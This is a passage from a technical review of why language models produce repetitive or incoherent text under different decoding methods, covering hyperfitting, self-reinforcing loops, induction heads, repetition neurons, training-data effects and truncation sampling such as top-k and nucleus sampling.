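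Translation and story generation also differ in their models and data, which makes a direct comparison hard to interpret. Riley and Chiang (2022), in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, avoided this problem by moving in small steps from translation to fully open-ended generation while keeping everything else fixed. Repetition and bias in output length both decreased smoothly as the task became more constrained. They had not expected the length bias to decrease, because earlier work had treated it as a translation problem. Both problems affected the most probable outputs, not the distribution as a whole.

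Riley and Chiang also found that the amount of entropy can't be the full explanation. Label smoothing, a training method that spreads probability more evenly over the vocabulary, also changes the entropy, but it didn't have the same effect. The source of the uncertainty therefore seems to matter, since having many good ways to continue a text is different from putting a little extra probability on every token.

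A base model faces both kinds of task. A request for the capital of Australia is close to translation, since the model has little choice about what to write once it starts to answer. A request for a story leaves far more choice, and greedy decoding should do worst on it.

### Hyperfitting

The strongest evidence that maximisation itself is not to blame comes from models that write well under greedy decoding after training that should have made them worse. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2025) continued training pretrained models on just 2,000 passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long, with 20 passes over the data, until the models predicted the passages almost perfectly. Developers normally stop long before this point, because a model that memorises its training data gets worse at predicting other text.

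The test used 300 texts from Wikipedia, fiction and BBC News. Each model was given the first 32 tokens of each text and generated the next 224. Annotators compared each continuation with the original without being told which was which. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which they preferred the model's continuation or judged the two equally good, when the model used greedy decoding.

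| Model | Before hyperfitting | After hyperfitting |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) | 4.9 | 34.3 |
| DeepSeek (7 billion) | 17.1 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 25.6 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 34.4 | 52.4 |

The three smaller models also did better than their original versions did with nucleus sampling. They rarely copied the fiction they were trained on. Fewer than 2 per cent of the continuations shared a run of more than ten tokens with it, and blocking such copying lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama's score only from 42.9 to 41.2.

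But they had become much worse at modelling human text. The same Llama's perplexity on the 300 texts rose from 13.1 to 103. The average probability it gave its top token rose from 48 to 74 per cent, whether or not that token was correct.

Greater confidence alone can't explain why hyperfitted models write better. Lowering the temperature also makes a model more confident, but it leaves the order of the tokens unchanged, so greedy decoding makes the same choices. Hyperfitting must therefore change which token ranks first. *Beyond Temperature* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that a hyperfitted TinyLlama chose a different token from the original model's top choice at 43 per cent of steps. About one token in eight was outside the original model's ten most probable. Adding a fixed bonus to the tokens that hyperfitting most often promotes made repetition worse, so which tokens it promotes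 must depend on the context.

These results rule out the claim that always taking the top token must produce bad text. They are compatible with the narrower claim that the most probable text is poor when the model's probabilities match the full variety of human writing, which those of hyperfitted models no longer do. Similarly, one could train a model of the coin until it predicted one ordinary, well-mixed sequence of heads and tails with near certainty. Greedy decoding would then produce a realistic sequence, even though the model's probabilities would be far from the coin's.

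Hyperfitting also counts against Holtzman and colleagues' doubts about the training objective, since it uses the same next-token loss as pretraining. But it works by minimizing that loss to an extreme degree on a tiny dataset, whereas they doubted that larger models or better architectures would be enough.

The quality of the resulting text is less clear. The annotators chose the continuation they preferred, and a fluent continuation can still be wrong. In one printed sample, the original Llama's output correctly dates the ratification of the US Constitution's Twelfth Amendment to 1804, while the hyperfitted version's output gives a made-up account that ends with ratification in December 1805. The hyperfitted 8-billion-parameter Llama also scored lower than the original on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 60.2 per cent against 66.6. The method doesn't work equally well on every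 model. Li and colleagues found that it barely reduced repeated word pairs in Qwen2.5-1.5B, although a version that trained only a small set of added weights in the last five layers reduced them by two thirds.

Carlsson and colleagues tested the hyperfitted models only with greedy decoding. Without a wide beam or an exact search, we can't tell whether the most probable complete text is now good, or whether it is still empty and greedy decoding doesn't find it.

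Ordinary instruction tuning may improve greedy text in a similar way to hyperfitting. In the last 96 tokens of DeepSeek's continuations, the share of distinct tokens was 32 per cent for the base model, 56 per cent for the chat version and 61 per cent for the hyperfitted base model. The chat version's predictions were also slightly more confident than the base model's, though far less so than the hyperfitted model's.

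## How repetition starts and why it sustains itself

Maximisation favours probable text, and a loop is very probable once it is under way, but this doesn't explain how a loop starts or why it continues. A loop starts when the model repeats a passage it has already written, and it persists if the second copy makes a third more likely. A model can be prone to starting loops without being prone to staying in them, and vice versa. For example, one model might often repeat a sentence once and then move on, while another might rarely repeat a sentence but never stop once it does.

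*Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a model trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Under greedy decoding, the model continued a passage about a lunar crater with one sentence on the crater's age and one on its location, then repeated the location sentence over and over. Such back-to-back repetition of a sentence is rare in the articles, at 0.02 per cent.

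### Self-reinforcement

Self-reinforcement is the rise in a span's probability with each additional copy in the context. Researchers measure it by feeding the model repetitions they wrote themselves and recording the probability of each next token. Because the researchers supply the repetitions, this method measures how strongly a loop would sustain itself once started, not whether the model would start it.

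Holtzman and colleagues found that, for the vast majority of phrases they tried, the probability of a phrase rose with each repetition. Phrase length made no difference, and the effect also appeared with randomly sampled phrases.

Xu and colleagues measured this effect in more detail on a model with 750 million parameters. Their example compares the probability of "oranges" after "I love oranges. I love" with its probability after "I love" alone. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, and repeated each one 100 times. After a single copy, more than 90 per cent of tokens were more probable than at their first occurrence, even in the random strings. Further copies raised the probabilities until they levelled off.

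With repetition, the probability of real sentences rose faster and higher than that of random strings. More generally, the more probable a sentence was initially, the more strongly it reinforced itself. Greedy decoding produces probable sentences, so it is especially likely to get stuck repeating its own output.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, extended the measurement to 200 repetitions and to eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They used sentences from English and Chinese Wikipedia, lines of dialogue, list items and code. They measured the log-odds of continuing the loop, log(q / (1 − q)), where q is the probability of the token that continues it. The median log-odds rose steeply over the first few repetitions and, in most cases, then kept rising slowly. After 200 repetitions, it ranged from 6 for Llama-3.2-3B to 18 for Gemma-2-9B.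 At a typical token, pure sampling would leave the loop about once in 400 draws if the log-odds were 6, and about once in 66 million if they were 18.

Instruction tuning therefore doesn't remove self-reinforcement. If tuned models loop less in practice, one reason may be that they start fewer loops.

Small increases in token probability matter because a sentence repeats only if every one of its tokens does. Under pure sampling, a 20-token sentence repeats in full 12 per cent of the time if each token has a probability of 0.9, and 82 per cent of the time if each has a probability of 0.99.

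A good model should show some self-reinforcement. A document that has printed the same line fifty times is probably a log file, a chorus or spam, and the line is likely to appear again. Even after one copy, the test makes repetition more likely. By the time the model predicts "oranges", the context contains "I love" twice, and a writer who begins two sentences the same way may well finish them the same way. Hardly any human text contains 200 copies of an ordinary sentence, so there is little to compare the model's predictions with at that point.

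### Induction heads

Most language models are transformers, which use components called attention heads to bring information from earlier tokens to the current position. A head gives each earlier position a score, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the information from those positions.

An induction head attends to whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, use the sequence "a b c d e c d e c d e", in which the expected next token is "c". In the standard account, the model gets there in four steps:

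1. A head in an earlier layer records at each position which token came just before it. Both later occurrences of "c" now carry the information that they followed "e".
2. The current token is "e", so the induction head looks for positions that followed an "e" and finds those two.
3. It copies the identity of the token at these positions, which raises the score of "c" as the next token.
4. The model writes "c". The same search now finds the tokens that followed "c" and raises the score of "d".

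None of these steps depends on what the tokens mean, so a string of random words can reinforce itself too. Each repetition also adds another match for the head to find.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this could produce a rise that levels off. Suppose a ten-token loop follows an opening of 100 tokens, and the head gives a matching position 20 times as much weight as any other. With k copies in the context, matching positions receive 20k / (20k + 9k + 100) of the head's attention. This is 16 per cent with one copy, 41 per cent with five and 59 per cent with twenty. The share can never exceed 69 per cent, because each copy also adds nine positions that don't match.

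*Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports a related build-up in reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer. Their attention concentrates on the beginning of the context and on the most recent tokens. Once repeated text fills the recent part, the attention on it rises abnormally, and the model assigns a higher probability to the same tokens.

Copying heads help with ordinary prediction because names and technical terms recur throughout a document. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) examined 300 cases of repeated word pairs in Wikitext-103. Almost half were grammatical, such as an article or conjunction, about a quarter belonged to the topic of the text, and the rest were fixed phrases such as "pair of". Hiding the earlier occurrences from GPT-2 made its predictions noticeably worse only for the topic words. A model that had not learned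 to look back at earlier occurrences of these words would therefore have a higher log loss.

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) switched heads off just as a repetition began, to test whether induction heads cause repetition. Switching off the top 3 per cent of induction heads sharply reduced repetition. But switching off randomly chosen heads also reduced it somewhat, and repetition increased again when a larger share of the induction heads was switched off. Induction heads contribute to repetition, but the later increase is hard to explain if loops depend on them alone.

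### Repetition neurons

Transformers also contain feed-forward networks, which process each position separately. Hiraoka and Inui looked in these networks for neurons that respond to repetition. They generated 1,000 repetitive texts with each of four pretrained models, which had about 2 to 3 billion parameters. They then compared each neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its average over the next 30.

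A small number of neurons became much more active, and their activation grew as the repetition went on. They were most common in the last layer, with a second group in the middle layers. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the middle-layer neurons detect the repetition and the last-layer neurons make the model copy.

Switching these neurons off at the start of a repetition reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25 per cent, or 35 per cent with the best settings. Switching off random neurons had less effect. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that repetition neurons are responsible for roughly 30 per cent of the problem and leave the rest as an open question.

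They also activated the neurons partway through texts that had not been repetitive. In a text about kitchen sinks, Gemma-2B finished the sentence it was writing, then copied sentences from before the intervention. So the neurons seem to promote copying from the context rather than particular words. Activating random neurons also produced many repetitive texts, though fewer. A loop can evidently start because something has disturbed the network's internal state, without any specific signal to copy.

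### Two kinds of repetition

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, provide evidence that different mechanisms can produce identical loops. They gave Pythia-1.4B, a base model, the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences and let it continue with greedy decoding. It repeated itself in 82 per cent of cases. For each of these, they compared two prompts that lead to the same loop. The natural prompt was the text that had led into the loop. The induced prompt contained only the repeated sequence, written out twice, so that the model had an example to copy.

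The model was confident from the start after natural prompts, but after induced ones its confidence began low and rose sharply around the second repetition. Two attention heads supported the loop in both conditions, though after natural prompts they became fully active only once the text contained two copies of the repeated passage. One other head contributed only after natural prompts and another only after induced ones. Most heads contributed slightly to the loop in the natural condition, whereas in the induced condition a few contributed strongly, most did almost nothing and some counteracted it.

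This suggests that something other than copying produces the first repetition, and that the copying heads produce the later ones once the context contains two copies.

The difference in confidence is weaker evidence than the difference in heads. Mahaut and Franzon selected the natural prompts because the model repeated itself after them, so every token of the first cycle was already its top choice. The induced prompts lacked the surrounding text that had made those tokens likely. The contrast between the heads was much smaller in the 70-million-parameter Pythia. They also had to run the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia at reduced precision, which makes its results harder to interpret.

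### Repetition in the training documents

If something other than copying produces the first repetition, the training text is an obvious candidate. Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020) conclude in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* that repetition is "caused by the traits of our language itself".

Under greedy decoding, a simplified model that sees only the previous word always follows a given word with the same next word. Once it reaches any word a second time, it must repeat everything in between forever. Because the vocabulary is finite, this must happen unless the text ends first.

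With sampling, the model has a chance of leaving. Let B be the table of probabilities that one word follows another, leaving out the end marker, and let m be the average number of different words that can follow a word. Fu and colleagues measure the tendency to repeat as

R = Σ_k tr(B²ᵏ) / mᵏ

where the sum runs over loop lengths k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The trace, tr(B²ᵏ), adds up over all words the probability of being back at the same word after 2k steps, as one would be after going round a k-step loop twice. Dividing by mᵏ allows for the number of paths that k steps could take. Under greedy decoding m is 1, and R can be infinite.

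Fu and colleagues then derive an upper limit on R that rises as words have more inflow. A word's inflow is its probability of coming next, summed over all the other words that could precede it. If 50 nouns are each followed by "of" with probability 0.4, they add 20 to the inflow of "of". Text can easily return to a high-inflow word from almost any other word, and each return is a chance to repeat.

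Real models condition on far more than one word, so returning to "of" doesn't force them to continue as before. Fu and colleagues extend their result to such models by assuming that the longer context shifts the one-word probabilities only slightly, and that these shifts are independent and average out to zero. Self-reinforcement violates this assumption because it raises the probabilities of a whole phrase together and gets stronger with every copy.

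Li and colleagues also blame the training data, but they point to repetition in the documents, not to inflow. Their main measure is the percentage of adjacent word pairs in a text that repeat an earlier pair. They sorted the documents in each of five collections by this measure, divided each collection into six equal parts and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Within each collection, models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

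Repetitive documents may differ from others in many ways, so Li and colleagues also intervened during training by hiding repeated phrases from the model's attention with probability 0.6. As a control, they trained other models with the same number of randomly chosen words hidden. The table gives the percentage of repeated word pairs in text the models wrote with greedy decoding.

| Training text | Human text | Ordinary training | Random words hidden | Repeated phrases hidden |
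|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-103 | 3.6 | 47.1 | 38.3 | 9.8 |
| FreeLaw (legal documents) | 2.8 | 51.7 | 38.8 | 10.2 |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 4.5 | 74.0 | 63.4 | 25.2 |

This is the best causal evidence in the dispute, but it isn't evidence about data alone. The repeated words stayed in the training text, and the models still had to predict them, but they could no longer do so by looking back at earlier copies. The experiment therefore shows that loops depend on a model learning to copy, and repetitive documents make copying worth learning. The change also made the models worse at predicting human text. On Wikitext-103, perplexity rose from 22.0 to 28.3, compared with 23.5 when random words were hidden.

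Li and colleagues also argue that earlier remedies worked because they happened to discourage repetition, and their test of one remedy supports this. Fu and colleagues had reduced repetition by merging high-inflow word pairs into single words. Li and colleagues found that this lowered the share of repeated pairs from 47.1 to 41.9 per cent. Merging only the high-inflow pairs that were also repetitive, about a quarter as much text, lowered it nearly as far, to 43.6 per cent. Merging an equal number of random high-inflow pairs raised it to 52.4 per cent.

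The case is weaker for a training method that penalises words already present in the context. Penalising all of them cut the share to 12.5 per cent, and penalising only the repetitive ones cut it to 17.5 per cent. But penalising a random selection of the same size still cut it to 23.0 per cent, so most of the benefit didn't depend on choosing repetitive words.

Repetition in the OPT base models fell steeply with size up to 6.7 billion parameters but little beyond that, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a great deal. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on different instruction data. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard set with little repetition, reduced the share of repeated pairs from 47.8 to 15.1 per cent. Fine-tuning on an instruction set they had made from Wikipedia text, which was almost twice as repetitive as Alpaca, raised it to 54.1 per cent. Putting training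 text into instruction form is therefore not enough to stop loops. However, the two sets differ in more than repetition, so this comparison can't show that repetition caused the difference in results.

### Different networks from the same documents

In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) compared 17 existing pretrained models and found that models trained on the same collection of documents don't behave alike, so the documents alone don't determine how a model repeats itself.

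The test gives a model two random tokens and takes its most probable next token. It then drops the oldest token and repeats with the latest two. Some runs end on a token that keeps producing itself, which is the smallest possible loop. Vera Zúñiga counted how many of 96 random starts ended this way. All the models in this table were trained on the Pile.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Starts ending on a self-repeating token |
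|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410 | 45.8% |
| RWKV-4 | 430 | 1.0% |
| Mamba | 370 | 1.0% |
| Pythia | 160 | 43.2% |
| GPT-Neo | 125 | 5.2% |
| RWKV-4 | 169 | 0% |
| Mamba | 130 | 0% |

Pythia and GPT-Neo kept their different patterns across a wide range of sizes. Both are transformers, so the type of architecture can't fully explain the difference. The larger GPT-Neo models and all the Pythia models most often reached the same token, a line break. Pythia then produced line breaks indefinitely, whereas GPT-Neo went on to other tokens. The training text may determine which token a model tends to reach, while something about the individual network determines whether the model keeps repeating it.

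Vera Zúñiga also checked the inflow theory. In 12 of the 13 models where the comparison was possible, the most common final token had very high inflow. But common words have high inflow because they are common. Compared with 50 tokens of similar frequency, the final token had higher inflow in only one model.

Vera Zúñiga sets out the comparison's narrow limits. It is observational, so it can't refute an experiment that changed the training. The models also differ in tokenizer, training schedule and data order, any of which might matter. The two-token window is far from normal use, and it leaves induction heads no earlier text to search. With a 16-token window, the self-repeating endpoints disappeared in four of six models. The result shows that training documents and model size don't fully determine a network's tendency to repeat, but nobody has shown that this measure predicts loops in ordinary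 generated text.

### Repetition as a fallback

The documents and the network's general tendencies don't explain why a model starts looping at one point in a text and not at another. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models fall back on repetition when they lack the knowledge to continue. A phrase already in the context was plausible once, so it is safe to write again.

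They distinguish three fallbacks: exact repetition, degenerate text and hallucination. They use "degenerate text" to mean text that follows a pattern without repeating exactly, such as a list of nearly identical web addresses, while Holtzman and colleagues use "degeneration" more broadly. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement.

Ivgi and colleagues used prompts that asked for more facts than exist, so that models would run out of correct answers. One prompt stated "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings" and then began a numbered list, although the rings have only five. They used 95 prompts of this kind, mostly with greedy decoding, and classified each item as correct, hallucinated or a repeat of an earlier one.

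Small Pythia models mainly repeated themselves. Larger ones gave more correct answers but also invented more false ones. The same shift occurred during the training of a single model. After only 2 to 4 billion tokens, Pythia-6.9B mostly repeated facts, and with further training it increasingly made them up. Instruction-tuned models also tended to repeat less and hallucinate more than their base versions. On prompts about people who don't exist, about 15 per cent of answers from Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters were hallucinations, compared with more than 30 per cent from larger ones.

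Within a single output, the order is reversed. Pythia-12B almost always began with correct answers, went on to false ones and ended with repetition. The pattern held for every combination of model and dataset tested. The change from false answers to exact repetition was gradual, because models often rephrased earlier statements in between.

The prompts explain part of this result. A model that has listed five colours and has to fill twenty more lines can only invent items, repeat itself or break the format. Ivgi and colleagues therefore removed the requested number of items from the prompt. The larger Pythia models still repeated fewer items on average than the small ones (9.7 against 16.4) and hallucinated more (6.2 against 2.9).

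The order within an output has another possible explanation. As a list grows, the model has more text to copy and self-reinforcement gets stronger, so repetition should become more common towards the end whether or not the model has run out of knowledge.

The account also seems to conflict with Mahaut and Franzon's finding that natural loops begin with high confidence. Ivgi and colleagues answer that a model can lack knowledge without spreading its probability over many tokens, because once it has settled on a fallback it may give the repeated token a high probability. This resolves the conflict, but it also means that entropy can't be used to tell whether the model was uncertain. Testing the idea therefore requires an independent way to establish which facts the model has learned. The prompts about invented people provide one, but ordinary text does not.

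### Hedging between steps the model cannot tell apart

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives a more exact version of the idea that loops come from uncertainty about how to continue. In its account, a model can be more likely to repeat a step than to move forward, even though its training text usually moved forward.

Suppose there are n kinds of situation, all equally common. In situation i, the training text takes the correct next step aᵢ with probability 1 − p. With probability p it takes an easy step a₀ instead, such as restating a fact. The easy step is the same in every situation. Now suppose the model can't tell the situations apart, so it has to use the same probabilities q₀, q₁, …, qₙ in all of them. Averaged over the training text, its log-probability for the true step is

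p × log q₀ + Σᵢ ((1 − p) / n) × log qᵢ

Training makes this as large as possible, subject to the probabilities summing to one. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each probability must equal the same constant λ, which gives p / q₀ = λ and (1 − p) / (n × qᵢ) = λ. Since the probabilities sum to one, λ must be 1, and therefore

q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p) / n

If the easy step has probability p and the n correct steps split the remaining 1 − p evenly, greedy decoding chooses the easy step whenever p is greater than (1 − p) / n.

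With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the training text moves forward 70 per cent of the time. The model gives each of the five forward steps a probability of 0.14 and the easy step 0.30, so greedy decoding takes the easy step. If that step leads back to the same decision, the model will take it again. The same would happen with only three indistinguishable forward steps, since each would get a probability of 0.23.

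Pure sampling would still move forward 70 per cent of the time, though it would choose the right one of the five steps only by luck. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of the easy step to 0.48, and lowering it to 0.2 raises it to 0.90. A perfect model could tell the situations apart and would give the correct step a probability of 0.7, so greedy decoding would move forward. By that standard, this kind of loop is due to the model's errors, which greedy decoding exposes.

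To see whether transformers behave like this, Pipis and colleagues trained small ones on walks through a graph. Each walk went from a start to a junction with five paths, then along one of them to a goal. At every point, the walk moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and went back to the start with probability 0.3. Transformers are known to have difficulty learning which path at the junction is correct. Under greedy decoding, the trained model often shuttled between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in only 5.5 per cent of cases, compared with the 20 per cent expected from picking a path at random. With shorter paths, which made the correct choice easier to learn, the loops disappeared.

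Loops also arose in a version of the task with nothing hard to learn, where the training walks took the five paths at random until they reached the goal. The model learned probabilities close to the correct 0.2 for each path, but its small errors persisted from one visit to the next. On 80 per cent of consecutive visits to the junction, it ranked the same path first. Greedy decoding therefore often repeated the same wrong path, and it reached the goal in 44 per cent of cases. Sampling raised this to about 99 per cent.

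These are artificial tasks, but Pipis and colleagues also tested real reasoning models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. They counted an answer as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Several of the models were students, meaning that their developers had trained them on solutions written by a stronger model, the teacher. These are results under greedy decoding:

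| Model | Answers that loop |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5 billion (student) | 30% |
| QwQ, 32 billion (teacher of OpenThinker3) | 4% |

None of these is a base model, so loops also occur in models trained beyond pretraining. Several instruction-tuned models without reasoning training looped very little on the same problems. Reasoning traces often revisit earlier steps and restate facts, so this difference fits the claim that repetitive training text leads to repetitive output.

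The difference in looping between student and teacher is harder to explain by the training documents alone, because a student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than the teacher. The small OpenThinker3 model also looped on 51 per cent of the hardest problems and only 13 per cent of the easiest, which fits the idea that loops begin where the next step is hard to find.

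On one problem, Pipis and colleagues took the student's text from just before its final loop and had the teacher continue it, again with greedy decoding. The teacher made substantial progress and didn't get stuck, so in that case the text didn't make a loop inevitable. The student gave too little probability to the steps that would have moved the solution forward.

Hedging explains how a loop starts, and a small change to the training data can make the loop reinforce itself as well. Pipis and colleagues repeated the graph experiment but replaced one in every thousand training walks with an endless walk back and forth between the start and the junction. An ordinary walk makes this round trip with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. By Bayes' rule, after six round trips the probability that the walk is endless has risen from 0.1 to 92 per cent, so a model that had learned the training data correctly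 should assign a high probability to the loop continuing. The trained model's probability of going back rose towards 1 as its loops went on. Without the endless walks in training, that probability stayed roughly constant, but greedy decoding could still loop because the probability of going back, 0.30, was already higher than that of any of the five paths.

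## Nucleus sampling and other rules that cut off unlikely tokens

Unlike greedy decoding, pure sampling hardly ever loops, but its text becomes incoherent. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large the opening of a news story about young whales stranded on the West Australian coast. With pure sampling, the model continued with a warning from a food safety authority, seabirds swept into the sea by "the Holden CS118", and a migration of the "umidauda", an animal that doesn't exist.

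If a model were perfect, its own samples would be about as predictable to it as human writing. GPT-2 Large has a perplexity of 12.38 on human text but 22.73 on its own samples, so the incoherence of those samples must come from errors in the model's probabilities.

### The unreliable tail

Holtzman and colleagues blame what they call the unreliable tail of the distribution, the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together get more probability than they should.

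Suppose unsuitable tokens together have a 2 per cent probability at each step. Spread over a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 0.0000004 per token, so any particular unsuitable token is very unlikely. But the chance that a text of n tokens avoids them all is 0.98ⁿ, which is 13 per cent for 100 tokens and 2 per cent for 200. On average, the first unsuitable token appears after about 50 tokens.

An unlikely token, once sampled, stays in the context and affects later predictions. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, show an extreme case with a much simpler model, which predicts each word from the previous four. The original model produced a passable description of a flight controller for a small drone. They then smoothed the model by giving every word in the vocabulary a little extra probability. The smoothed version began a medical sentence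 but soon produced a string of unrelated words. After one random word, the last four words form a sequence that never occurred in training, so the model's next prediction depends only on the extra probabilities. A neural network predicts better in unfamiliar contexts, so its text should deteriorate less abruptly.

Training does little to remove the tail of unlikely tokens. Taking 2 per cent of the probability away from the suitable tokens adds only −log 0.98 = 0.02 to the log loss, which would raise a perplexity of 12.13 to 12.38. But if the model gives a token a probability of zero and that token then occurs, the loss is infinite. Training therefore favours giving every token at least a small probability, even though this ruins most long samples.

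### Top-k and nucleus sampling

Truncation sets the probability of some tokens to zero before the draw and rescales the rest. If A is the set of tokens that remain, the new distribution is:

P′(x) = P(x) / Σ_{u in A} P(u) for x in A, and P′(x) = 0 otherwise

In top-k sampling, A contains the k most probable tokens. In nucleus sampling, also called top-p, A is the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p:

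Σ_{x in A} P(x) ≥ p

In the earlier example of the late train, nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 keeps "snow", "strike" and "fog", whose probabilities add up to 0.95, and removes "king". Dividing each of the three probabilities by 0.95 gives 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16.

Top-k keeps the same number of tokens at every step, whereas the nucleus varies in size. Two invented distributions show why this matters. In the first, which is peaked, the model follows "Once upon a" with "time" at a probability of 0.95, "midnight" at 0.02 and "summer" at 0.01, and spreads the remaining 0.02 evenly over 1,000 unsuitable tokens. In the second, which is flat, the model follows "Her favourite book was about" with any of 500 suitable tokens at a probability of 0.0019 each, and spreads the remaining 0.05 evenly over 5,000 unsuitable ones.

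| Rule | Peaked: suitable tokens kept (of 3) | Peaked: chance of an unsuitable token | Flat: suitable tokens kept (of 500) | Flat: chance of an unsuitable token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 3 | 2% | 500 | 5% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 3 | 0.08% | 40 | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 3 | 1.3% | 500 | 0.15% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 500 | 0 |

With k = 40, top-k keeps 37 unsuitable tokens in the peaked case and removes 460 suitable ones in the flat case. Raising k to 640 keeps all the suitable tokens in the flat case but lets in more unsuitable ones in the peaked case. If each step has a 1.3 per cent chance of picking an unsuitable token, only about 27 per cent of 100-token texts would avoid them all. Nucleus sampling removes the whole tail in both cases, but it also removes "midnight" and "summer" because "time" alone reaches the 0.95 threshold.

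### What the GPT-2 experiment found

Holtzman and colleagues compared these rules in the experiment where greedy decoding looped so often. The table gives their results for random sampling. HUSE measures, from 0 to 1, how hard it is to tell the generated texts from human ones.

| Text | Perplexity | Ends in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
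| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

Among these rules, nucleus sampling comes closest to human text in perplexity. The rules differ little in how often they cause looping. In 5,000 texts, there were 11 loops with pure sampling, 18 with nucleus sampling and 39 with top-k sampling at k = 40, compared with 14 in the human texts. Top-k with k = 640 matches the human rate exactly.

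Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) introduced HUSE in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*. They wanted a single measure of quality and diversity because human judges can recognise a bad text but can't notice good texts that a model never produces. For each text, they record its average log-probability per token under the model and the average of 20 people's ratings of how typical it seems. A simple classifier uses these two numbers to guess whether a person or the model wrote the text. HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate, so it is 0 if the classifier is always right and 1 if it does no better than chance.

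The two numbers are enough in principle because the best possible classifier depends only on how probable a text is among human texts and how probable it is under the model. The model provides the second number directly. The ratings are a proxy for the first, and on a collection of Reddit comments they correlated closely with how often a sentence occurred (r = 0.92).

Combining human ratings with the model's probability can reverse which setting scores better. When Hashimoto and colleagues lowered the temperature of a summarisation model from 1 to 0.7, the score based on human ratings alone rose from 0.58 to 0.92, but HUSE, which also uses the model's probability, fell from 0.53 to 0.26. Individual summaries looked better, but together they covered much less of what people write. Lower coverage probably also explains the very low HUSE of top-k with k = 40, whose text is far more predictable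 than human text.

Truncation creates a difficulty for this measure because a single truncated token gives a whole text a probability of zero, and people use such tokens regularly. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) found that nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 rules out 3.9 per cent of the tokens that human writers chose, averaged over five open models. If these tokens were scattered independently, only about one in 2,900 human passages of 200 tokens would contain none. A classifier could therefore recognise nearly all human texts because the truncated model could not have written them.

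When Holtzman and colleagues first applied HUSE, top-k and nucleus sampling scored close to zero, although people favoured their output. They therefore smoothed the truncated distributions by mixing in the original distribution with a weight of 0.1, and used this mixture to generate the texts for scoring. The 0.97 is therefore the score for a version of nucleus sampling that still draws from the tail at up to about 0.5 per cent of steps, not for the version people normally use.

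Nucleus sampling's lead over top-k with k = 640 is also too small to mean much. Holtzman and colleagues rated 200 generated texts per method. If the classifier compared them with a similar number of human texts, chance would typically move a score of this size by about 0.05, more than the difference between 0.94 and 0.97. The scores clearly show that k = 40 was too small. A large enough fixed k does nearly as well as nucleus sampling, despite its theoretical disadvantage.

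Holtzman and colleagues still prefer nucleus sampling because they find that a large k leads to incoherence. In the whale story, the top-k sample with k = 640 switched immediately to the closure of a pumping station, while the nucleus sample stayed on marine life for a while before apparently confusing whales with birds. This compares only one sample from each method, though, and neither is good.

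### Undoing the smoothing

Cutting off unlikely tokens can help even when decoding involves no random sampling. Shaham and Levy pruned every next-token distribution to its nucleus and then searched for the most probable translation among the texts that remained. With p = 0.6, this search scored 40.6 BLEU, close to the 40.8 of the best beam search. The pruning removes the end-of-document token wherever it is unlikely, which rules out most of the empty translations that an unpruned exact search returns. With p = 0.9, which removes fewer tokens, the score fell to 27.8, so the cut had to be severe. Even then, the method did not improve on an ordinary narrow beam search.

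This shows that removing unlikely tokens can repair a bad distribution, but not why low probability is a good sign that a token doesn't belong. Hewitt and colleagues answer this with a model of the error itself. They treat the network's distribution P as a mixture of the true distribution P* and a smoothing distribution Q:

P(x) = λ × P*(x) + (1 − λ) × Q(x)

Here λ is close to 1, and Q is nearly uniform, giving every token about the same small probability. On this view, training adds the smoothing to avoid infinite losses, and truncation is meant to undo it by finding the tokens that P* allows.

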